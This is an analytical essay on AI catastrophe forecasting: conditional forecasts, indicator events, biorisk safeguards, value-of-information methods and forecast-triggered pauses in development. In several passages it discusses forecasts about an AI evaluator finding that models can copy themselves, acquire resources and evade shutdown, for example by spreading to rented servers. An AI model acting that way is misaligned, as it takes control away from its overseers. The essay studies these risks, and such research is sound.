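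In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) came close to asking about an intervention. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept the most advanced models proprietary and protected them against *jailbreaking* (attempts to get around the models' restrictions), and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

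The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is easier to interpret causally than most conditional forecasts. The experts had to assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards, so they couldn't take the safeguards as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. This is like comparing 20% with 10% in the high-danger column of the law example. Some confounding may remain, because countries that require screening might also be more careful in other ways, or might have adopted it after an attack.

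The fall to 0.4% doesn't show that the safeguards would remove nearly all the risk that AI adds, because screening could also stop people who had no help from AI, and part of the reduction may therefore come from the original 0.3%. The fall of 0.85 percentage points also applies only if AI becomes this helpful to non-experts. To estimate the overall benefit of the safeguards, we would also need to know how likely that is and what the safeguards would achieve otherwise.

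The figures from a two-day workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute in 2023 are harder to interpret. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports medians from about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts, with an average of five or six answering each question.

| Forecast | Condition | If the condition holds | If not |
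|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves recursively | US restricts API access | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve themselves recursively | US restricts API access and model exports | 60% | 90% |
| More than ten developers are at the frontier in 2030 | US limits computing power | 68% | 51% |
| US limits computing power by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |

An API is the channel through which other software uses a model. The restriction would stop language models from calling their own APIs, which agents such as Auto-GPT might use to improve the software built around them. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a certain level of ability.

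Aldred concludes that raising the chance of an API restriction could have a high impact. If the 23-point difference is causal, raising that chance by ten points would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. But participants gave the restriction only a 7% chance of passing by 2027, so a future in which it passes is probably unusual in other ways. A government might adopt the restriction because agents were already improving themselves, which would make the restriction look less effective than it is. Or a cautious government might adopt it along with other measures, which would make it look more effective than it is.

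The forecasts for the two policies are also hard to combine. Participants gave the API restriction and export controls together a 5% chance, which leaves 2% for the restriction alone. An overall 67% chance of self-improvement with the restriction would then imply about 85% with the restriction alone, not far below the 90% without it. Most of the apparent benefit would therefore come from adding export controls. This calculation is fragile, since changing the 5% to 4% would lower the 85% to 76%, and medians from such small groups needn't be consistent.

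The participants' reasons provide better evidence of a causal claim than the numbers alone. They expected limits on computing power to increase the number of frontier developers because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more of it. People can examine this argument about the policy's effect even if they doubt the 68% forecast.

The catastrophe forecast shows that participants expected the same kind of confounding as in the law example. They thought an accident would make a limit on computing power three times as likely, so news of the limit should triple the odds that an accident had come first. However, an event counted as a moderate catastrophe only if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Because the definition included political concern, the 20-point difference may overstate the effect of the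 accident itself.

### Signs that need not be causes

Confounding isn't a flaw in an indicator used only as a warning. Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. The signs don't have to cause the outcome. Useful signs may even be easier to find among events that cause nothing, such as the publication of test results.

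Parry, Williams and colleagues studied such a case in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to language models and the internet and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% for the first group and 12% for the second. After learning the results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

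The trial measured the causal effect of access to AI on novices' success, but its results don't cause or prevent outbreaks. Forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. A later trial would show whether the safeguards had become more urgent.

But a sign is useful only while it stays associated with the danger. In the 2025 biorisk study, experts said the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, although most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. Yet the later group of forecasters still gave an initial estimate of 0.3%, even though their question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They may not have known about the test result,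 or may have doubted that a model that did well on the test would be much help to a novice.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using a forecast itself as the warning. AI systems with access to companies' code and research notes would estimate the probability of disasters if current development continued, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of each policy's effects are in principle more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the policy's details. Forecasts that assume current development continues are simpler, and can show that some action is necessary but not which action to take.

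Even these forecasts can be confounded if they are conditional on a company's choices. One of Abaluck's examples is the chance of a biological disaster if OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced safeguards. The company might do so only if its own tests had found little danger, which would make the forecast low. It would be too low for a model that the tests had found dangerous.

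## How far the estimates can be trusted

Every ranking of indicator events depends on someone's estimates, and the most important estimates are about an outcome that may be impossible to check before 2100. When the probabilities are very small, an error that a forecaster would hardly notice can move an event from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.

### Errors of half a percentage point

Suppose a forecaster puts U at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average in the conditional-trees study, and gives an indicator event a 10% chance. P(U|C) can then be at most 2.5%. The table shows how the event's share of maximum depends on P(U|C), and where it would rank if added to the nine superforecaster scores listed earlier for that study.

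| Forecast of U if the event happens | If it does not | Share of maximum | Place among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.244% | 0.03% | 9th |
| 0.5% | 0.222% | 0.64% | 6th |
| 1% | 0.167% | 4.5% | 2nd |
| 2% | 0.056% | 19.6% | 1st |

Going from 0.5% to 1% multiplies the share by seven. Choosing between them means judging whether one in 200 or one in 100 such futures ends in extinction, and no forecaster has ever had feedback on a judgment like that.

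Checks for consistency catch only some errors. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants estimated the probability of the outcome, P(U), the probability of an intermediate event, P(C), and the probability of the outcome if the event happened, P(U|C). Rosenberg and colleagues calculated P(U|not C) from these three estimates, so the four numbers are consistent, but any mistake in the first three carries over to the fourth. For example, if a forecaster gives the outcome a 20% chance and the event a 65% chance, and would raise the outcome to 25% if the event happened, then P(U|not C) must be 10.7%. If the forecaster gave the event a 75% chance instead, P(U|not C) would be 5%, and the event's share of the maximum possible value of information would rise from 3.1% to 5.8%. A forecaster who estimated P(U|not C) directly might have given neither 10.7% nor 5%.

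A ranking also omits events that nobody proposed. For the median person in each camp of that study, more than 90% of the uncertainty would remain even after their own best event. Some of that uncertainty is about the decades after 2030, but some is probably about developments missing from the list.

Even a development that someone foresaw can fall outside a forecasting question's rules. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

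### The case against using the numbers for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that restricts open release of AI models should be able to explain why to the particular people and companies it burdens. A probability can't provide that explanation unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it.

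They see three possible sources for such an estimate. The first is past observation, which is how insurers estimate the risk of a car accident. But AI has never caused an extinction, and they think the usual comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are no guide to the risk of losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of observed small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, at least 100 times the figure from the superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

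Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are almost no help in deciding whose estimates of rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to distinguish the better forecaster with 95% confidence. The Brier score would require about a trillion.

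These numbers are so large mainly because most of the imagined questions are about fairly likely events, where luck affects the scores far more than the second forecaster's small flaw does. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. A tournament of that size is feasible, so forecasters' skill with rare events is measurable in principle. The objection still holds for extinction from AI, because skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to it.

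Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases are plausible, though nobody has measured their size. Their argument about incentives is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should expect a better score from reporting the average, 0.505%, than from reporting 1%.

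They have no objection to forecasts used for research or to help private decision-makers. A foundation that uses a ranking to choose which question to study restricts nobody's freedom, so the argument about justification is much weaker there. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, a commentary on public warnings about AI, Davila Montenegro (2026) agrees that a precise figure can't make up for imprecise evidence. But researchers can still investigate mechanisms, test parts of the argument and ask for expert judgments, if they state their assumptions and explain which observations would change the forecast. Conditional forecasts provide that explanation directly. Molly adds that correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than building one, so conditional forecasts can help other people even when the numbers are wrong.

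### Probabilities that depend on the description

The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more radical argument, which would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner needs starting probabilities, and a standard way to set them is to favor theories with short descriptions. The length of a description, and therefore the starting probability, depends on the language used. A takeover by a deceptive AI can be described in few words within a framework built around AI alignment, but needs many in one built around institutions and medical benefits.

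The choice of language for describing theories could change the estimate greatly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group of theories implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and another implies 1%. Each bit saved in a description doubles a theory's starting weight. In a language where the first group's descriptions are five bits shorter, that group gets 32 times the weight of the second, and the overall probability of catastrophe is 87%. In a language where the second group's descriptions are five bits shorter, the probability is 3.7%.

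Evidence normally corrects such differences, but the essay claims that it can't here, because both groups of theories predict the same thing until the catastrophe happens, so another safe year favors neither. Some events could even widen the disagreement. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, people using one framework may see a sign that capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while people using the other may see a warning that will bring regulation in time.

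The forecasts from 2023 show that the essay's claim about evidence is too strong, though it is closer to the truth for years when nothing alarming happens. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that an evaluator would find AI able to replicate and evade shutdown by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If an evaluator did find this, someone undecided between the two should multiply the odds in favor of the concerned forecaster by 25. If 2030 arrived with no such finding, those odds would fall by only about a quarter.

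It also argues that "permanent loss of humanity's potential" is impossible to define precisely enough to calculate, because recovery might always come later. This is a good reason to avoid the phrase in a forecasting question, but it doesn't affect the question McCaslin and colleagues used, since anyone alive in 2100 could check whether the population had fallen below 5,000.

### Whether a ranking can survive wrong numbers

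One reply to skeptics is that setting priorities requires only the order of the events, which may be right even if the probabilities are badly wrong. This is correct for some errors. Suppose a forecaster gives U a 0.25% chance and two events a 10% chance each. The first event would raise the forecast of U to 1% and the second to 0.5%, so their shares are 4.5% and 0.64%. If every forecast of U is ten times too low, the corrected shares are 6.9% and 0.98%. If instead each event really has a 25% chance and the forecasts conditional on them are right, the shares are 5.9% and 1.1%. The first event stays well ahead in both cases.

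The order is much more sensitive to an error that affects only one event. If the correct forecast given the second event is 1.2% rather than 0.5%, that event would rank above the first. The superforecasters' scores for the 2030 questions were almost uncorrelated between their two rounds of ratings, which suggests that such errors are common.

The 2023 collaboration also tests whether rankings stay similar when people disagree about the level of risk, since its two camps differed by a factor of more than 100. Of the 36 questions due by 2030, only three were among the ten with the highest median shares in both camps: the evaluator's finding, evidence of misalignment, and intergovernmental action on AI safety. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 36 would have 2.8 questions in common on average. The low overlap is probably due more to the camps' different pictures of how AI could go wrong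 than to careless estimates. But a funder who doesn't know which camp is right about the level of risk can't assume that the ranking would be the same either way.

### The record on AI forecasts

No one has a record of forecasting over many decades, so the nearest evidence comes from shorter forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

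Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on four measures of AI progress in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters also did no better than they would have by assuming no change or by extending the current trend. But both superforecasters and experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

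Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on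 economic growth or employment.

Even recent forecasts have gone out of date within weeks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a hard programming test in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked.

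Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case from the following spring. The panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

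A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, so a long run of upward revisions suggests a bias. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Alexander notes that as late as this summer, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026. These misses aren't independent, since someone who misjudged the underlying trend once would be wrong about most benchmarks. But that person would also underestimate the probability of most indicator events that involve new capabilities.

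None of this shows whether forecasts of catastrophe are too low. In the May and June 2026 survey, LEAP's experts estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is faster than the experts expect, their overall forecast of 5% by 2100 should rise toward 10%, provided that their conditional forecasts are sound. The record on benchmarks gives us a reason to doubt the probabilities they attach to each scenario, but very little evidence about whether the conditional forecasts of 2% and 10% are accurate.

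The panel expects smaller disasters much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% to 18% chance by then.

### Do people update as they said they would?

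Conditional forecasts can be tested without waiting for 2100. When an indicator event happens, forecasters should change their estimates of U by about as much as they had predicted. Several events from the 2023 collaboration have now happened, at least in part. The table gives the median forecasts of existential catastrophe that each camp said it would hold if each event happened and if it did not.

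| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Happened in substance |
| AI becomes highly skilled at forecasting | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Largely happened |
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | No full finding |
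| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | No sign of it |

AI's success in mathematics surprised almost everyone, but participants had said it would tell them very little about catastrophe. Its median share was 0.29% in the concerned camp and zero among the skeptics. If they meant this, their risk estimates should have barely moved. The forecasting event should have roughly doubled the median skeptic's estimate, but that event is less clear-cut. Although the professional and AI teams were almost level in the latest Metaculus contest, Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

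The study's best crux, an evaluator finding that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, appears not to have happened in full. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which some LEAP panelists took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and METR found that the same model could complete longer software tasks than its predecessors. These are partial signs, but neither shows that a model can do all three. The event's wording is also open to dispute, because evading shutdown could mean starting new copies on rented servers or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is far harder.

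One event from the conditional-trees study is on track to happen. On average, superforecasters gave a 33% chance that revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030, and said this would multiply the risk of extinction by 2.5. Todd reports that superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. A forecaster who gave the study's average answers and now puts the event's chance at 66% should already have raised their extinction forecast by about 70%, from 0.25% to 0.43%.

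No one appears to have published new extinction forecasts from the original participants since early 2024, so it is mostly unknown whether anyone has made these updates. The best evidence of people changing their minds comes from LEAP. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier, rating on a ten-point scale how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of other technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved in the direction that events suggested, and the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, moved further. But the scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so it can't show a change in perceived risk.

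The surveys on biological risk described earlier offer a closer test, with mixed results. The experts had said that the risk would rise fivefold if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it by the time a later group gave its starting estimate, but that estimate was no higher than the experts' had been. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. The later group did lower its median after seeing the results of the laboratory trial.

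Individual researchers have publicly changed their views, though usually without giving numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Concerned participants had hoped in 2023 for a change of mind in the opposite direction. Without probabilities from both before and after the change, nobody can compare it with a conditional forecast.

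The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its 22 participants for new estimates now instead of waiting for 2030. But so much has happened since 2023 that a skeptic whose estimate had risen from 0.12% to 0.3% might have trouble saying which event caused the change. Asking again within days of each new event would make the cause easier to identify, and would show whether participants remember what they once said would change their minds.

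## The decision value of learning about an event

The *decision value of information* is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision maker learns a fact before choosing. This depends on what they could do with that knowledge, so even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts wouldn't show which event is worth learning about. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in 1961. In 1966, Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because that also depends on the consequences.

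### A funder with two options

Suppose a funder can pay for technical safety work or governance work, but not both, and that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The table gives invented figures for how much each kind of work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Governance work | 1 | 3 | **2.0** |
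| Better option for each pace | 2 | 3 | **2.5** |

Without knowing the pace of progress, the funder should choose governance, which cuts the risk by 2.0 points on average. A funder who learned the pace first would choose technical work if progress were fast and governance if it were slow, which would cut the risk by 2.5 points on average. Learning the pace is therefore worth 0.5 points. All of this value comes from the fast case, in which the uninformed funder would have made the wrong choice.

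Suppose the risk before any funding is 10% overall, 12% with fast progress and 8% with slow progress. A major incident has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 20%, while its absence would lower the risk to 8.9%. The incident's information gain is 0.007 bits, more than twice the 0.003 bits for the pace of progress. Suppose the incident would also double the benefit of both governance and technical work but reveal nothing about the pace. The benefit would then be 4 points for governance and 3 for technical work after an incident, and about 1.8 and 1.3 without one. The funder would choose governance in either case, so learning whether the incident will happen has no value for this choice.

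### Perfect, partial and imperfect information

The general formulas compare the best choice with and without an answer. Let V(a) be the benefit of option a, which depends on facts the decision maker doesn't know, and let E mean the average over those unknowns. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the value of learning all of them before choosing:

EVPI = E[max V(a)] − max E[V(a)]

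The maximum in each term is over the options. In the first term, the decision maker can choose a different option for each state of the world, while in the second they must choose one option for all of them. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one variable, X, while the rest stay uncertain:

EVPPI = E[max E(V(a) | X)] − max E[V(a)]

Learning whether an indicator event happens has this kind of value. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) uses the same formula with X replaced by a study's result, which may be wrong. *Value of Information* (2017) adds that if the benefits and the study's cost are in the same units, researchers can subtract the cost from the EVSI and look for the sample size that maximizes the difference.

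To see how partial and perfect information differ, suppose the governance figures in the table are averages over two equally likely cases, whatever the pace of AI. If governments are receptive, governance work cuts the risk by 2 points with fast progress and 6 with slow progress. If they are unreceptive, it achieves nothing. Learning only the pace is still worth 0.5 points. Learning only whether governments are receptive is worth 0.75 points, and learning both facts is worth no more, because once a funder knows how governments will respond, knowing the pace doesn't improve the decision. As with information gain, the values of overlapping facts can't simply be added together.

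Suppose the benefits are those in the original table, but researchers can predict the pace correctly only 80% of the time. If they predict fast progress, the expected benefit is 1.8 points for technical work and 1.4 for governance. If they predict slow progress, it is 1.2 for technical work and 2.6 for governance. Choosing the better option each time gives an average of 2.2 points, which is 0.2 more than without the study, so the study is worth 0.2. A study that is right 65% of the time would reduce the funder's uncertainty about the pace but would be worth nothing, because the funder should switch to technical work only if the chance of fast progress exceeds two thirds.

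Information gain, which the forecasting studies call the "value of information", has no term for options or benefits. Dai and colleagues note that it equals decision value under the logarithmic scoring rule, where the only choice is which probability to report. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats estimation as a "decision" about what number to report, and measures the benefit of new data by the fall in variance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from a general definition, the expected reduction in loss, and derives both information gain and variance by choosing different loss functions. Information gain is therefore a legitimate special case of decision value, and Frankel and Kamenica's result, described earlier, connects it to a weighted range of other decisions, but the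 funder is not deciding what number to report.

### Whether the answer comes in time

If the pace of AI will become clear only in 2030 and the funder must commit the whole budget in 2027, learning the pace is worth nothing for that decision. Most of the events that the experts in the conditional-trees study found most informative were due after 2030, so they would also come too late.

A funder who can wait has a third choice, which is to hold the money until the answer is known. This yields 2.5 points, minus any benefit lost to the delay, so it beats funding governance now only if the delay would lose less than a fifth of the benefit. The funder could also spend half the money on governance now and let the answer decide where the other half goes. If half the money always buys half the benefit, the average benefit is 2.25 points. This keeps half the value of the information and delays only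 half the spending.

Economists call this kind of flexibility a *real option*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy a system now, wait for better models or run a small pilot. It can't recover the cost of deployment. If it waits, it can see how far AI advances before paying that cost, and if it runs a pilot, it can learn how to use the technology. In the model, a pilot has value only because it changes what the company can do at the later decision. *Control fast or control smart* describes similar analyses of when to begin controlling a disease outbreak, since acting very early can be a mistake.

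Learning about a risk from AI can also require taking that risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where developing or deploying the technology further reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where time alone reveals them. Learning by doing may irreversibly scale up something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned or how much the company ignores harm to others.

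Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a speed limit that changes with new information. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in control, and lets the company go no further. They prove that no other rule in their model gives society a better worst-case result. A company that stays below the limit does so to keep the option of stopping, and its caution also benefits society. The proof assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. It does not show where to set the limit for any real technology.

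### Applications to catastrophes

To decide how much to spend on a study, the funder has to compare percentage points of risk with dollars. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposed a way to do this for global catastrophic risks (GCRs) without putting a price on civilization, which published estimates value at anywhere from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett measures each option by how much each dollar spent on it reduces the annual probability of catastrophe. The value of research is then the most a funder could pay for it without making the whole program less cost-effective than acting immediately.

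If the funder spends its $100 million on governance, the risk falls by 2.0 points. Knowing the pace would raise the benefit to 2.5 points, so the funder could pay up to $25 million extra for that knowledge and still reduce the risk by at least as much per dollar. The 80% accurate study would be worth up to $10 million.

Barrett's example covers asteroids, dark comets that are hard to see with telescopes, and nuclear war. The first option is to track and redirect asteroids for $7.5 billion, which wouldn't help with comets or war. The second is to stockpile a year of cheap food for everyone on Earth for $1.8 trillion, which would help people survive all three. Barrett gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions and drew 10,000 sets of values from them.

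| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Better option on average | Food stockpile | Asteroid tracking |
| Chance that it really is better | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | **$2 billion** | **$400 million** |

Including nuclear war changes both the best choice and the value of research. Barrett concludes that analysts should consider many catastrophic risks together, because a measure that looks wasteful against one risk may be worthwhile against several.

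The dollar figures are much less reliable than that general point. With nuclear war left out, research would change the choice in only about ten of the 10,000 simulated cases, so the $400 million depends entirely on those ten. Barrett's final formula also averages a ratio across the simulations, although the equation it comes from divides one average by another. For the funder above, the final formula would give $50 million instead of $25 million, and when the options differ greatly in cost, it can give too low a value instead. Barrett presents the example only as an illustration, and it omits budget limits and decisions about timing.

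A study of Ebola shows more clearly that forecasts can disagree widely with little effect on a decision. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, reran 37 published models of the disease in a simulated population of 10,000. Without any intervention, the projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. Such disagreements had caused intense public debate during the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. Yet safer funerals were the best of five interventions in 22 of the models, and reducing transmission in the community was best in another ten.

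Learning which model was right before choosing an intervention would have cut the expected number of cases by 11%. Learning only whether the model should represent hospitals and funerals separately would have cut it by 9%, and learning only whether the outbreak would be large or small would have cut it by 1%. A score based on forecasts of the outbreak's size would have ranked learning the size above learning the model's structure. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* found a similar pattern in a later comparison. The models all ranked full reopening as the worst strategy, but their projections of how many people it would infect varied widely.

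The 11% figure depends on assuming that every intervention would change its target by 30%, whatever the cost. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, added uncertainty about effectiveness, along with costs and budgets. In that version, better information could cut expected cases by more than 50%. Both studies covered the same outbreak, so a low value of information may only mean that the analysts left out the uncertainties that matter most in practice.

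No one appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for a portfolio of AI research or policies. The closest work ranks research areas by other criteria, such as importance multiplied by tractability in *Expert Survey* (2025). One reason may be that the necessary estimates don't exist. Participants in the forecasting studies estimated how likely catastrophe would be if an event happened, but the funder needs the causal effect of each option in each case, which takes four numbers even in the simplest example. The 2025 biorisk survey provides only one of these, the effect of a package of safeguards if AI becomes very helpful to non-experts.

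### Forecasts that trigger a pause

One way to give an indicator decision value is to specify in advance what will happen when it reaches some level. Under Abaluck's June 2026 proposal, described earlier, AI forecasts of disaster would trigger a pause in development. Several AI evaluators would make forecasts for the next one, three, six and 12 months. The pause would end once the forecast risk of disaster if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period.

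Other proposals tie safeguards to capabilities a model has already shown. Abaluck objects that the dangerous change may come first, in an ability nobody was measuring. Forecasts conditional on continued development also avoid a circular problem. If evaluators expected a pause at a forecast of 5%, an unconditional forecast might never reach 5%, because the expected pause would keep the risk down.

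The questions would be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In Abaluck's biological example, the outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to a particular OpenAI model as a substantial contributing factor. Such disasters are too rare to show whether the evaluators are accurate, so the evaluators would also forecast more frequent events, including model release dates and scores on biology tests. Before relying on the evaluators, regulators would compare their accuracy with that of human forecasters.

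Once a trigger exists, other events matter to the regulator's decision only if they could move the forecast across it. Suppose a pause would halve the risk of disaster over the next year, and the regulator considers a pause as bad as one percentage point of that risk. Pausing is then worthwhile if the forecast exceeds 2%. The forecast is now 1.5%, and a safety test has a 30% chance of raising it to 3%. At 3%, a pause would remove 1.5 points of risk and do the equivalent of one point of harm, for a net benefit of 0.5 points, so the test is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. If the regulator had set the trigger at 5%, the test would be worth nothing, because a forecast of 3% would not lead to a pause.

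Abaluck considers action clearly necessary if the chance of extinction within a year exceeds 10%, but leaves the choice of threshold to later work. That choice is hard to postpone, because the right threshold depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. If a pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold in the example would be 10% instead of 2%. The regulator therefore needs at least a rough forecast of the policy's effect, which is the kind of forecast Abaluck hoped to avoid.

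Companies could also hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck proposes audits, penalties for concealment, and evaluators who come from several developers and whose names are kept from the companies. Without such measures, using the forecast to trigger a pause could make the forecast less accurate.

### Decisions nobody has listed

Decision value is difficult to use mainly because the analyst must specify the options and their benefits, and a small change to either can reverse the ranking of events. Suppose the funder could also pay for vaccines, which are worth as much as a 3-point cut in AI risk whatever happens with AI. Without further information, vaccines are now the best choice. Learning the pace is worth nothing, because governance could at best match the vaccines. Learning about the incident is worth 0.1 points, because the incident has a 10% chance of raising the benefit of governance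 to 4 points and changing the choice. The incident had no value in the original analysis only because the funder had already decided to spend the money on AI.

The strongest reason to use a broader score is that information that improves the overall picture may help with decisions no one has thought of yet. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its rankings for governments, companies and foundations that face many different decisions, some of which won't arise for years. Nobody in 2022 could have listed all the choices governments would face because of AI by 2026. Someone who can get information for free and ignore it if it's irrelevant should never expect to choose worse because of it.

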